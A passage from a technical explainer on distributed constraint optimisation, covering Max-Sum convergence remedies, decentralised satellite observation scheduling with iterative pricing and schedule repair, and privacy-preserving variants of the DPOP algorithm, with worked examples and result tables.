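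When the messages do settle, the solution is often good. Yair Weiss and William Freeman proved in 2001 that, if there are no ties, no group of agents can then lower the total by changing their values together, as long as each connected part of the group contains at most one cycle. The four-agent instance has only one cycle, so its settled messages must give the optimum. In a 10 × 10 grid, the guarantee covers some groups of more than 50 agents, whereas MGM-2 considers only pairs.

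However, the messages often fail to settle. Farinelli and colleagues ran Max-Sum for 50 cycles on 3-colouring problems with 10 to 25 agents, most of which had no perfect colouring. Between 55 and 93 per cent of the runs did not settle. When they had each agent's function also count clashes among its neighbours, every run settled, within about 13 cycles on average. With 25 agents, the solutions had on average 0.44 more clashes than the optimum, compared with 0.98 for DSA, but Max-Sum sent at least ten times as much data.

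### Damping

Damping mixes each new message with the previous one:

message sent = λ × previous message + (1 − λ) × newly calculated message,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a message moves only a tenth of the way towards its new value in each round, which smooths out the swings.

Damping does not remove the double counting. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains that damping leaves the fixed points of a system unchanged, so the messages can settle only where they could have settled without it. In the four-agent instance with λ = 0.5, x2's difference rises from 3 to 4 and then to 5, one round later than without damping. In the ring of three, damping ends the oscillation, but the messages settle where all three agents are indifferent between 0 and 1.

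Damping nevertheless works well in practice. Cohen, Galiki and Zivan (2020), in *Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting*, tested it on random problems with 50 or 100 agents and ten values each, and on scale-free networks, meeting scheduling and graph colouring. They ran 50 instances of each kind for 5,000 rounds. Plain Max-Sum did badly. With λ = 0.7 or 0.9, the best assignment found during the run was, on average, significantly better than DSA's, except for λ = 0.9 on graph colouring.

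Cohen and colleagues found that, even with damping, the messages in most cases did not settle within 5,000 rounds, and that the agents found their best assignments along the way. This conflicts with the usual explanation that damping helps by making the messages settle. On the random problems with 100 agents, their current assignments were worse than DSA's, but the best ones they had visited were better. On graph colouring, λ = 0.9 produced a small repeating oscillation, while lower values led to more exploration and better solutions. To use the best assignment from a run, the agents have to record it, as in the anytime version of DSA.

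The choice of λ may also explain why Okamoto, Zivan and Nahon, who developed GDBA, had earlier found damped Max-Sum inferior to standard local search. They used λ = 0.5, whereas in *GDBA Revisited* damped Max-Sum with λ = 0.7 or 0.9 was the strongest rival to DGLS.

### Splitting constraints

Damped Max-Sum can be slow when two strong preferences nearly balance. Cohen and colleagues describe a chain of four agents who must all choose a or all choose b. A constraint at one end adds a cost of 100 for a, and one at the other end adds 99 for b, so b is better by 1. The agent at the end with the cost of 99 switches to b only after the damped message about a rises above 99. With λ = 0.9 this takes 44 rounds, plus the time the message needs to travel along the chain.

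One solution is to split each constraint into two nodes whose tables add up to the original table. This gives the messages more weight relative to the tables. If the constraint that costs 99 becomes two nodes that cost 49.5 each, the message has to exceed only 49.5, which takes 7 rounds instead of 44. The idea comes from earlier theory, and *Message-Passing Algorithms* (2010) also combines it with damping.

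Splitting adds cycles, so it can do harm on its own. In one example with three agents and two evenly split constraints, plain Max-Sum oscillates between poor solutions, although the original graph is a tree. With λ = 0.5, it settles on the optimum after 17 rounds.

In the larger tests, Max-Sum with splitting but no damping found much worse solutions than DSA. With λ = 0.9 and even splits, the messages usually settled within a few tens of rounds, on better solutions than DSA's. An uneven split, with 95 per cent of each cost in one node and 5 per cent in the other, took longer to settle. On random problems with 50 agents, its solutions became better than the even split's after about 500 rounds, probably because the agents explored more before settling. Splitting doubles the number of messages per round, which is worthwhile if it saves hundreds of rounds. It also lets agents reach good solutions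 when they cannot record the best assignment.

### One direction at a time

Another remedy is to stop messages from travelling in cycles. Zivan and Peled (2012), in *Max/Min-sum Distributed Constraint Optimization through Value Propagation on an Alternating DAG*, fix an order of the agents and send messages only from earlier agents to later ones. This graph has no directed cycles, so the messages converge after a number of rounds linear in the size of the problem. The agents then repeat the process in the opposite direction, so that information from both ends of the order reaches everyone.

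Information can still reach an agent by two paths. In the triangle of the four-agent instance, x1 affects x3 both directly and through x2, and the two messages may be based on different values of x1. Value propagation prevents this. Each agent also sends its current value, and the constraint nodes calculate costs for that value alone instead of choosing the value with the lowest cost. The combined algorithm is called Max-sum_ADVP. Zivan, Parash and colleagues (2017) proved that its solutions improve with each phase until they stop changing.

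Fixing the values makes the algorithm behave more like local search, so poor assignments at the start of value propagation lead to poor results, as Chen, Deng and Wu point out in *An Iterative Refined Max-sum_AD Algorithm*. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, Max-sum_ADVP's current assignment was often better than damped Max-Sum's, but the best assignments that damped Max-Sum visited were better still.

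Agents can also fix their values one by one. *Improving Max-Sum through Decimation to Solve Loopy Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Cerquides, Emonet and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that runs Max-Sum for a while, fixes some of the variables, and continues with the rest. Fixing a variable removes the cycles that pass through it. The user chooses when to fix variables, which ones and at what values, and some combinations of these choices outperform the leading alternatives on the Ising model, a standard test problem from physics.

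### Bounded Max-Sum

None of these remedies limits how far the result can be from the optimum. Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues (2010), in *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm*, obtain a limit by cutting the factor graph down to a tree. They maximise utility, but for costs the method works like this:

1. Weigh each link between a constraint and a variable. The weight is the most that this variable can change the constraint's cost while the others stay fixed.
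2. Keep the heaviest links that form a tree, and drop the rest. The agents can do this among themselves with a standard distributed algorithm.
3. Where a constraint has lost a variable, assume that variable's worst value.
4. Run Max-Sum on the tree, which gives an exact optimum T for the simplified problem. Then calculate the true cost of the resulting assignment.

If all constraints are pairwise and the dropped links have a total weight of B, then

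T − B ≤ optimal cost ≤ cost of the assignment found ≤ T.

The assignment found therefore costs at most B more than the optimum.

In the four-agent instance, if one variable of a constraint is fixed at 0, changing the other moves the cost between 1 and 2. If it is fixed at 1, the cost moves between 2 and 0. The larger change is 2, so every link has a weight of 2. Dropping one link of the triangle, say the one between x3 and its constraint with x1, leaves a tree. The worst cost of that constraint is 2 whether x1 is 0 or 1, so it no longer affects the choice. The best assignment on the tree is all ones, with T = 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The optimum is therefore at least T − B = 2 − 2 = 0. The true cost of all ones is also 0, so the agents have proof that it is optimal.

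The proof is rarely that complete. In the ring of three, the method settles on an optimal assignment with a cost of 1, but it can guarantee only that the optimum is at least 0. It can also miss the optimum. Rogers and colleagues give an example with two variables and utilities, where the dropped link has a weight of 3. The assignment found is worth 10, the optimum is 12, and the guarantee limits the optimum to 13. (The paper puts the value of the assignment at 11, but its tables add up to 10.)

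On sparse random graphs small enough to solve exactly, bounded Max-Sum found solutions with at least 95 per cent of the optimal utility. It typically guaranteed only that the optimum was no more than 1.23 times the utility found. Plain Max-Sum usually found slightly better solutions but gave no guarantee of their quality. On one problem with 16 agents, plain Max-Sum reached an average utility of 261, compared with 247 for the bounded version and an optimum of 265.

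The method is much less suited to dense graphs. Cohen and colleagues found that its solutions had relatively high costs on random problems, including some with 50 agents and constraints between 70 per cent of the pairs of agents. Such a problem has about 858 constraints, and a tree can preserve both links for only 49 of them.

### Constraints with many variables

Even small messages can take a lot of computation. To calculate one, a constraint node has to find the best combination of values for all its other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the mobile-sensor model described earlier, a target within reach of eight sensors gives 390,625 combinations to check in every round.

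Rogers and colleagues reduce this work in two ways. The first is to remove values that cannot be optimal before Max-Sum starts. Each constraint sends a variable the lowest and highest utility that each of its values could contribute, and the variable's agent adds these up. In their two-variable example, the first variable has three values, worth between 5 and 11, between 9 and 12, and exactly 2. The third can never be the best, so the agent deletes it, which may let other agents delete values too.

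The second method uses branch and bound inside a constraint node to search the combinations. It needs reasonably tight bounds that are quick to compute, which the modeller has to derive from the application. For a team of five simulated sensors, pruning reduced the number of combinations to search by up to 92 per cent.

Some constraints have a structure that makes the search unnecessary. In the radar problem, a target's cost depends only on how many sensors track it. The node can therefore sort the sensors by the extra cost of each one joining. If m sensors join, the lowest-cost choice is the first m in the list, so the node only has to compare the possible values of m. With 20 sensors in range, it sorts 19 numbers and compares 20 totals instead of checking 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations for each message entry. Daniel Tarlow, Inmar Givoni and Richard Zemel published fast methods of this kind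 in 2010.

### Low-power and mobile sensors

Farinelli and colleagues designed their version of Max-Sum for battery-powered sensors with very little memory. They ran it on Chipcon CC2431 chips, which have an 8-bit processor and 8 kilobytes of working memory. DPOP would not have fitted in that memory, because even on their colouring problems with ten agents, its largest message had 2,187 numbers, or about 8.7 kilobytes.

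Each chip showed its chosen colour with a light, and two chips counted as neighbours when their radio signals were strong enough. As people moved the chips around, the neighbours changed, and the chips kept choosing new colours to avoid clashes. The algorithm never had to restart, because the chips exchanged messages continuously. *Max-Sum Decentralised Coordination for Sensor Systems* describes this laboratory demonstration as an intermediate step towards scheduling when the sensors in a real network sleep and wake.

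Mobile sensors have a harder problem, because the best place for one depends on where the others go. Rogers and colleagues simulated five sensors that measured a slowly changing quantity, such as temperature or gas concentration, on a grid of 26 by 26 points. Each sensor's variable was its path for the next few steps, in one of eight directions. Its utility was the information its measurements would add to those of the other sensors. A statistical model estimated this information and predicted the values at unvisited points. After moving, the sensors built a new factor graph and planned again. In an earlier account of this work, Stranders, Farinelli and colleagues reported prediction errors up to 50 per cent lower than when each sensor greedily chose its own best move. Bounded Max-Sum came within 2 per cent of the optimum.

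These sensors could occupy the same point, which real robots cannot. *Collision Avoiding Max-Sum for Mobile Sensor Teams* (Pertzovskiy, Zivan and Agmon, 2024) therefore uses two kinds of constraint node, one for covering targets and one for preventing collisions. The robots use the same messages to plan coverage and avoid collisions, instead of planning coverage first and finding conflicts afterwards.

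### Learning how to combine messages

Damping uses one λ for every message and every round, and the best value varies from problem to problem. *Deep Attentive Belief Propagation* (2022) replaces it with a neural network that takes the factor graph and the current messages as input and sets a separate damping factor for each new message. The network also sets a weight for each incoming message, whereas ordinary Max-Sum weights them all equally. It needs no solved examples, because it trains on the instance being solved to reduce a smoothed version of the total cost. This training is hard to distribute, since no single agent knows the total cost.

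*Circular Belief Propagation* directly addresses the double counting in probabilistic models. Its method learns how much of each message repeats what a node sent earlier, and subtracts that part. In the ring of three, this would cancel the preference that returns to x1 from both sides.

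## Large and changing problems: scheduling satellites

The algorithms so far assume that the agents can write down the whole DCOP and that it stays the same while they solve it. Neither assumption holds for a large constellation of Earth-observing satellites, because there can be millions of possible observations and new requests arrive while the satellites are still carrying out the old plan. Operators have traditionally planned on the ground, well in advance, and sent each satellite its commands, but this is too slow for floods and fires. According to *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations*, crews fighting a wildfire often need an update every 30 minutes.

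### The observation-scheduling problem

In Zilberstein and colleagues' formulation, each satellite is an agent. A request specifies a place on the ground and a time window for imaging it. Each opportunity for a satellite to fulfil a request is a yes/no variable, which is 1 if the satellite makes that observation. Each observation takes a certain time and produces a certain amount of data.

The hard constraints apply to each satellite separately:

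- It cannot make two observations at once, or observe while it is sending data to the ground.
- It needs enough time between observations to turn its sensor from one target to the next.
- The data it collects before its next contact with a ground station must fit into its memory, and it must be able to send all of it during that contact.

The last rule can limit a satellite to much less data than its memory can hold. A satellite with 125 gigabytes of memory and a link that carries 62.5 megabytes per second can collect only 18.75 gigabytes before its next contact if that contact lasts five minutes.

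The aim is to maximise the number of fulfilled requests. If x1 to xk are all the opportunities to fulfil a request, on any satellite, then the request contributes

1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)…(1 − xk).

This is 0 if every variable is 0 and 1 otherwise, so a second image of the same place adds nothing. Equivalently, each unfulfilled request has a cost of 1.

### Why a single DCOP fails

These rules define a DCOP, but no algorithm described so far can handle it at full size. Suppose 60 satellites each get two opportunities to observe a city. The constraint for that request covers 120 variables, and its table would have 2^120 entries. The formula replaces the table, but the constraint still makes all 60 satellites neighbours. With hundreds of requests around the world, almost every satellite shares constraints with almost every other. The induced width is far too large for DPOP, and even local search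 requires each agent to message nearly the whole constellation in every round.

Satellites may also not know which others are their neighbours. In the 2026 paper on continual operations, each satellite knows that the others exist but not what they can observe. To include the sensor's turning, a modeller has to list every possible observation and start time in advance.

### Agents with many variables

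A satellite can make some of its decisions without communicating with other agents, but most DCOP algorithms assume one variable per agent and cannot take advantage of this. Two standard conversions make a problem fit that assumption. Compilation merges all of an agent's variables into one, so a satellite with 20 possible observations gets a single variable with 2^20 values, about a million. Decomposition creates a separate pseudo-agent for each variable, so the satellite spends time passing messages between its own pseudo-agents.

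Fioretto, Yeoh and Pontelli, in *Multi-Variable Agent Decomposition for DCOPs* (2016), separate an agent's interface variables, which share constraints with other agents' variables, from its remaining variables. For each combination of interface values, the agent uses an ordinary solver to find the best values for the rest. The distributed algorithm handles only the interface variables.

In their example, one agent owns x0, x1 and x2, another owns x3 and x4, and only x0 and x3 share a constraint across the two. All variables are 0 or 1. The agents' own solvers give these results:

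| x0 | x3 | First agent's best cost | Second agent's best cost | Shared constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 33 |
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The agents have only four combinations to compare instead of 32. With AFB as the distributed algorithm, they exchange 13 messages. With a pseudo-agent for each variable, they exchange 98, and the pseudo-agents inside each agent exchange another 60.

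The gain can be large when agents own many variables. In a radar problem, each controller ran 16 radars, each with four scanning directions. Compilation would give each controller 4^16 values, over four billion, and this approach solved none of the instances. With six controllers, AFB took 3.2 seconds of simulated time with the new method and 178 seconds with pseudo-agents. With the new method, it finished in 42 seconds with ten controllers, but with pseudo-agents it reached the ten-minute limit at eight controllers.

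The advantage shrinks as more variables become interface variables. This is a serious limitation for satellites, because nearly every observation one satellite could make competes with another satellite's opportunity to observe the same place.

### Assigning first, scheduling second

Zilberstein and colleagues get round this by changing what the satellites have to agree on. If one satellite is going to observe Lima, the others need that fact but not the time or angle of the observation. The shared DCOP therefore only assigns each request to at most one satellite. Each satellite then tries to schedule its own requests, and can use any solver to do so. The tests used an integer-programming solver, which typically took milliseconds.

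The DCOP does not model pointing, memory or downlinks, so it may assign a satellite more requests than it can schedule. One remedy is constraint generation. If a satellite cannot schedule all the requests assigned to it, the agents add a constraint that forbids that set and solve the DCOP again. But the new constraint rules out very little. If only two of a satellite's 30 requests clash, the next assignment can replace one of the other 28 and still contain the same clash.

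Iterative pricing gives more specific feedback. It keeps a price for every pair of request and satellite, starting at 0, and repeats four steps:

1. The agents solve the assignment DCOP. Giving a request to a satellite is worth 1 minus the price of that pair.
2. Each satellite schedules as many of its requests as it can. If it has to choose, it gives each request a weight of 1 plus its price.
3. If a satellite could not schedule a request, the price of that pair rises by a fixed step, α.
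4. The process stops when every assigned request has a place in a schedule, or after a set number of rounds.

A failed assignment therefore scores worse in the DCOP. But if the satellite receives the same request again, the satellite gives it more weight than before.

Suppose that satellite A passes Quito and Lima at the same time and can observe only one of them, and that satellite B can observe only Lima. Let α be 0.5. In round 1 all prices are 0, and the DCOP happens to assign both cities to A. Satellite A picks Lima, so Quito fails. The price of giving Quito to A becomes

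old price + α × (assigned − scheduled) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5,

and the assignment is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The next two rounds complete the plan:

| Round | Worth of Quito to A | Worth of Lima to A | Worth of Lima to B | Assignment | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both to A | Quito |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | both to A | Lima |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Quito to A, Lima to B | none |

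In round 2, A gives Quito a weight of 1.5 and Lima a weight of 1, so it observes Quito. Lima's price at A then rises, and in round 3 Lima goes to B.

The same example shows why the method cannot guarantee an optimal plan. With α = 15, the first failure would reduce the worth of giving Quito to A from 1 to −14. The best DCOP solution would then leave Quito unassigned. The remaining assignment would succeed, and the process would stop with one city observed instead of two. Prices never fall, so Quito could not return to the plan. Zilberstein and colleagues call their method a coordination heuristic, to distinguish it from the pricing methods in mathematical optimisation that inspired it.

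### What the last 12 per cent costs

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the method on a simulated constellation of 60 satellites in low orbits, with two ground stations. Each of the 20 instances covered six hours, or about four orbits. The requests were to observe cities from a list of 634, in the first half of the period, the second half, or both. They ran every algorithm 20 times on each instance, with up to 25 rounds of assigning and scheduling.

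The third method in the comparison, neighbourhood stochastic search (NSS), is an earlier algorithm designed for this problem. It uses the geometry of the orbits to divide the satellites into groups and give each group a share of the requests, starting with those that the fewest satellites can fulfil. Each group then runs a local search similar to DSA.

| Method | Requests fulfilled | Messages |
|---|---|---|
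| Iterative pricing | 99.2% | 1,331,750 |
| Neighbourhood search | 87.0% | 84,180 |
| Constraint generation | 86.7% | 696,087 |

No plan can fulfil more than 100 per cent of the requests, so the pricing method's plans were on average within 0.8 percentage points of the optimum. This average covers only these 20 instances, and the gap may be larger on others.

For every 1,000 requests, pricing fulfils 122 more than neighbourhood search, but it takes about 16 times as many messages (roughly 22,000 per satellite for a six-hour plan, compared with 1,400). Links between satellites can be unreliable, and some operators pay for them. Pricing makes sense if the links are good and each image is valuable, for instance because a customer has paid for it. Neighbourhood search is safer if the links are slow or expensive, or if the requests are likely to change before the satellites can carry out the plan.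 Constraint generation sent eight times as many messages as neighbourhood search for no better result, so there is little reason to use it.

The pricing method's performance also depends on the algorithm used within it and on the step size, α. The 99.2 per cent came from a variant of regret matching with α = 15. All the regret-matching methods fulfilled over 90 per cent of the requests, while MGM-2, DSA and Max-Sum fulfilled less. DSA had been the best algorithm on graph colouring in the same paper. The step size had a drastic effect on most of the algorithms, and the results use the best value found for each. The large step probably did little harm because most cities could be observed by several satellites, so a request that failed at one could go to another. An operator with fewer satellites would have to tune α again.

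### When the problem changes

A dynamic DCOP is a sequence of ordinary DCOPs, one for each period between changes. The agents do not know the next DCOP in advance. In the standard definition, they do best by solving each DCOP optimally.

This definition does not suit satellites, as *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning* shows with two small examples. In one, two agents each have a battery that lasts for a single task. The first task is worth 2 if agent 1 does it and 1 if agent 2 does, so the optimal choice is agent 1. Then a second task arrives, worth 3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Agent 1 has no power left, so agent 2 does it and the total is 2 + 1 = 3. Giving the first task to agent 2 would have been worse at the time but led to a total of 1 + 3 = 4.

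In the other example, an agent can do a task worth 1 now or a task worth 2 tomorrow. It schedules the task worth 2, but someone cancels that request overnight. Each schedule was optimal when the agent made it, yet the agent ends up with nothing. The paper therefore counts a request only when a satellite has made the observation.

When the problem changes, agents can solve the new one from scratch or repair the old solution. Repair is attractive if most of the problem is unchanged, and it also avoids needless changes to plans that people or machines are already following.

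### Repairing an optimal solution

DPOP is well suited to repair because each agent's table depends only on the part of the tree below it. Petcu and Faltings (2005), in *Superstabilizing, Fault-containing Multiagent Combinatorial Optimization*, make it self-stabilising, meaning that it always returns to a correct state after a disturbance if no others follow. The agents run DPOP's three phases continuously, as processes that maintain the tree, the tables and the values. Each process becomes active again when something it depends on changes.

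Suppose the four-agent instance is at its optimum of all ones when the cost of x2 and x4 both being 1 rises from 0 to 3. Agent x4 now sends x2 the table (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), and x2 sends x1 (4, 2) instead of (4, 0). The best choice for x1 is still 1, so x1, x2 and x3 keep their values. Only x4 switches to 0, and the new optimal cost is 2. The repair requires only these two new tables, and x3 does nothing.

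Some changes trigger no messages at all. If every cost between x2 and x4 rose by 3, x4's table would become (4, 3). Before comparing tables, the agents subtract the lowest entry in each table from every entry, which gives (1, 0) both before and after the change, so x4 sends nothing.

After a single change that leaves the tree intact, the agents need at most one new table for each link on the longest branch, and at most one value message per constraint. They keep their old values while the new tables travel up the tree. If their clocks agree, they can also wait until every agent has received a new value and then switch together. Petcu and Faltings point out that this matters when the variables are settings in a factory, where trying random values during a search could be dangerous.

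When 27 preferences changed at once in the earlier 200-agent meeting problem, the agents reached the new optimum in 48 steps. But self-stabilising DPOP sends tables as large as those of ordinary DPOP, so it is no use for a constellation where nearly all the satellites are neighbours of each other.

### Repairing a satellite schedule

For satellites, the paper on continual operations extends neighbourhood search with a repair step. The new algorithm is called D-NSS, and after every change each satellite does the following:

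1. It works out its group and the group's requests from the orbits, which takes no messages.
2. It deletes observations that nobody wants any more, then goes through its other opportunities in random order and adds those that fit.
3. It exchanges lists with its group, showing which requests each satellite has scheduled or already fulfilled, and adjusts its schedule. The group repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

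The adjustments in step 3 are partly random, as in DSA. If one satellite has already made the observation, the others drop the request. If three satellites have scheduled the same request, each keeps it with probability 1/3, so on average one keeps it. If no satellite has scheduled a request, the satellites try to fit it in, and may remove one other observation to make room.

The paper compares this with starting again from random schedules, and with DSA over the whole constellation. On small instances, a central solver that knew all the changes in advance supplied the true optimum. These are averages over ten one-day problems for each of two constellations, modelled on the Dove and SkySat satellites of the company Planet:

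| Method | Dove: below optimum | Dove: data sent | SkySat: below optimum | SkySat: data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-NSS (repair) | 1.87% | 7.3 KB | 0.14% | 240 KB |
| NSS from scratch | 2.59% | 13.2 KB | 0.48% | 400 KB |
| DSA with repair | 4.22% | 981 KB | 1.17% | 10,460 KB |
| DSA from scratch | 3.80% | 718 KB | 1.22% | 7,789 KB |
| Random, no messages | 2.53% | 0 | 14.95% | 0 |

Repair improved neighbourhood search on both constellations and cut its messages by 40 to 45 per cent. DSA, however, sent more data with repair than without it and found slightly worse schedules for the Dove constellation. Satellites that filled their schedules at random, without communicating, did surprisingly well on the Dove problems, probably because there was little to coordinate with 200 satellites and at most 500 requests. On the SkySat problems, coordination made a difference of almost 15 percentage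 points.

On problems with thousands of requests, D-NSS produced schedules nearly as good as the best that a central heuristic could find with full knowledge of the changes. Rescheduling from scratch sharply reduced quality after each change, while repairing the existing schedule hardly reduced it. Repair loses this advantage when nearly all the requests are replaced at once, because almost nothing is left to repair.

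These results look much better for neighbourhood search than the 87 per cent in the comparison with pricing. The constellations, time windows and numbers of requests differed, so how far neighbourhood search falls behind pricing probably depends a lot on the instance. Neither paper tests pricing on changing problems.

### Deciding whether to replan

A satellite can miss observations while it plans, because its processor is slow and has other work to do. In the paper's method, each satellite therefore decides whether a change justifies a new plan. It compares the most its group could gain with the observations the group would miss while planning. It assumes that a new plan could fulfil every request, and that the other satellites would miss as many observations as it would itself.

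Suppose a group of five satellites has 100 requests, and its old plan would still fulfil 96 of them after a pause for planning. A new plan can add at most four. If a satellite would miss one observation during the pause, it estimates a loss of five for the group, which is more than the new plan could gain, so it keeps the old plan.

In simulations where planning took five minutes and few requests changed, this rule cut messages by 20 to 70 per cent, and the satellites fulfilled almost as many requests. When planning took hours, the rule also increased the number of requests fulfilled, by up to about 30 per cent. The rule works with local search because the other satellites can carry on if one does not take part. A complete algorithm that relies on a pseudo-tree may then fail or lose its guarantee.

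### From simulation to orbit

NASA intends to try distributed scheduling in space with FAME (Federated Autonomous Measurement), a project led by its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). NASA's *FAME* describes a system that allocates requests among commercial and government satellites without a central mission controller. According to JPL, the project started in summer 2025, with plans to run on seven spacecraft by spring 2026, 20 by late 2027 and, as a stretch goal, 60 by summer 2028. In July 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues expected scenarios like theirs to be tested in flight in 2027 and hoped the tests would use their algorithms.

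Some of the components have already flown. JPL and its partners demonstrated dynamic targeting on Hammer, a satellite built and operated by Open Cosmos. In dynamic targeting, a satellite analyses images on board and uses them to decide where to point its sensor next. In low orbit, it has 30 to 60 seconds to do this before it passes the target. Dynamic targeting takes only one satellite, so there is no DCOP to solve. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (November 2026) reported a scheduling demonstration by Ubotica, one of the FAME partners.

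The closest precedent for planning by several satellites together is Starling, an earlier mission with four small spacecraft. NASA credits it with the first fully distributed automated planning on board multiple spacecraft. FAME's target for late 2027 is 20 spacecraft, a third of the number in the pricing simulations.

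## Whether to distribute: privacy, incentives and lost messages

Satellites have a clear reason to plan among themselves, because they are often out of contact with the ground, but many other DCOP applications don't. If one computer can collect all the cost tables, a central solver is usually simpler than a distributed one and often faster.

The four-agent instance is easy to solve centrally because agent x2 already has three of the four cost tables. If x1 sends it the fourth, x2 can check all 16 assignments and send the other three agents their values. This takes four messages, compared with 14 for DPOP and 16 for SyncBB.

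A central computer can also use the same methods. DPOP is a distributed form of bucket elimination, a standard central algorithm that builds the same tables but doesn't need to send them. In the graphics-processor version described in *Accelerating Exact and Approximate Inference for (Distributed) Discrete Optimization with GPUs*, the central form also avoids two memory transfers per variable, because the tables can stay on the graphics card.

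Few papers time DCOP algorithms against a central solver. *Impact of Problem Centralization in Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms* compares ADOPT and the mediator-based OptAPO with ordinary centralised branch and bound. Earlier comparisons counted only cycles, and OptAPO needed fewer than ADOPT. The paper also counts the computation within each cycle and the delay between cycles, and on this measure ADOPT was faster than OptAPO over a range of delays.

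These delays slow any distributed search. On the meeting problem with two agents and two meetings, ADOPT took between 14 and 8,450 cycles, depending on the formulation. At 50 milliseconds per message, the agents would wait between 0.7 seconds and about seven minutes. If one agent had sent its preferences to the other and received a plan in return, the two messages would have taken a tenth of a second.

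### Reasons to distribute anyway

A meeting-scheduling problem may have no natural centre. Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008) point out in *M-DPOP* that each person attends only a few meetings, but the other participants have meetings of their own, and so on. It is therefore hard to find a set of meetings that one computer could schedule separately from the rest. This argument for distributing the problem is strong when the participants belong to different organisations, but much weaker inside a company that already keeps everyone's calendar on one server.

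Limited bandwidth isn't always a good reason to distribute, because sending every constraint to a centre can take no more communication than running a distributed algorithm. Suppose 100 agents, each with ten possible values, are linked by 300 pairwise constraints. Their tables contain 300 × 100 = 30,000 numbers. Even if each number crosses 20 links, that makes only 600,000 transmissions. A thousand rounds of DSA could take as many, and with an induced width of 8, DPOP's largest table alone would contain 100 million numbers. Bandwidth favours distribution more clearly when the tables are hard to write out, as they are for the depots in the routing problems.

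Another argument for distributing is that a problem may change before a central solver has collected it, as Petcu (2005) argues in *Dynamic Distributed Optimization for Planning and Scheduling*. But a distributed solver also takes time, and a central one needs to receive only the tables that have changed. The argument is strongest when the central solver is hard to reach, as it is for satellites, or when the agents can repair their plan locally.

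Finally, a central computer is a single point of failure, but distribution does not automatically remove this weakness. In basic DPOP, a parent waits for a table from every child, so one broken agent can stop the root from choosing a value. Local search tolerates failures better, because the neighbours of a broken agent can continue with the last value it sent.

### What ordinary messages reveal

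Privacy is probably the most common reason for distributing a problem, but keeping the data on separate machines does not keep it secret. In the meeting problem with private copies, only Ann holds her costs of 3, 0 and 1 for starting M1 at 9, 10 and 11. If the agents run DPOP with Bo's copy of M1 at the root, Ann has to report the lowest cost for each of Bo's possible times. Both copies must have the same time, so she sends (3, 0, 1), and Bo learns all of her costs from a single message.

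Putting Ann at the root does not solve the problem. Cy then sends Bo the table (2, 0, 4), again an exact copy of the private costs. Bo passes (0, 2, 0) on to Ann, who can tell that holding M1 at 10 would cost somebody else 2.

Search algorithms reveal costs only for the values they try. In ADOPT, for example, if Bo's copy is at 9, Ann reports a cost of exactly 3. However, the running time of search algorithms and the number of messages they send depend on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, which in meeting scheduling indicates how busy people are. DPOP does not have this leak, which is one reason Léauté and Faltings built their secure solvers on it in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*.

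Agents may want to hide four things: who takes part, which agents share constraints, what the constraints are, and which final values the agents choose. Even the identity of the participants can be sensitive. If a chief executive is arranging meetings with a journalist and with the head of another company, the journalist could guess at a merger just from learning that the other company is involved.

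### A secure version of DPOP

The simplest of the secure solvers, P-DPOP+, disguises DPOP's tables with codenames and random numbers. Léauté and Faltings present it for constraint satisfaction, where the cost is the number of broken constraints, but the same steps work on the four-agent instance:

1. Agent x1 makes up a codename for itself and for each of its values, and sends them privately to x3. Say that α stands for 0 and β for 1. It sends x2 a different set of codenames.
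2. Agent x1 also sends x3 a key, which is a large random number for each value. Say 700 for α and 300 for β. (The real keys had 128 bits.)
3. Agent x3 works out its usual table, replaces x1's name and values with the codenames, adds the key, and sends the result to x2.
4. Agent x2 adds its own costs and x4's table, removes its own variable as usual, and sends the result to x1.
5. Agent x1 recognises its codenames, subtracts the key and chooses a value.
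6. The chosen values travel down the tree under the same codenames.

This is the table that x2 receives from x3:

| x1's value, in code | x2's value | True cost | Cost that x2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 2 | 702 |
| α | 1 | 2 | 702 |
| β | 0 | 2 | 302 |
| β | 1 | 0 | 300 |

Agent x2 can still find its best reply, because both rows for α contain the same random number, and so do both rows for β. It can calculate that choosing 1 lowers the cost by 2 in the β rows, but it cannot determine the true costs or whose values α and β are.

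x2 has another codename for x1, so it has to treat the two codenames as separate agents. It sends x1 four numbers instead of two: 704, 702, 302 and 300. Only the first and last use the same value of x1 under both codenames. x1 subtracts the key from these two and gets 4 and 0, as in ordinary DPOP. On larger problems, the extra dimensions can make the tables much bigger. The P-DPOP variant avoids this by using one codename per variable, but it reveals more about which agents share constraints.

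The keys work only when a table depends on an agent higher up than the parent, so they cannot disguise Ann's table. In satisfaction problems, P-DPOP+ adds a random number to every non-zero entry of such a table, which hides how many constraints are broken. When the entries are costs, this could change which plan is best. Ann's only protection is that Bo may not know whether the table describes only Ann or also other people.

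Two stronger versions prevent more of the leaks. In P3/2-DPOP+, only the root learns its value, and the agents repeat the upward phase with each variable as the root in turn. P2-DPOP+ also encrypts the entries so that agents can combine them without reading them, and all the agents must cooperate to decrypt anything. The encryption requires the variables to form a single chain, which increases the width.

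Léauté and Faltings tested all of these on 3-colouring problems, with a limit of ten minutes:

| Version | What it hides completely | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP | who takes part | 10 to 100 times slower than DPOP on larger graphs; under 30 seconds for 22 agents |
| P-DPOP+ | who takes part | could not go beyond 12 agents |
| P3/2-DPOP+ | who takes part, final values | 10 to 1,000 times slower than P-DPOP+ |
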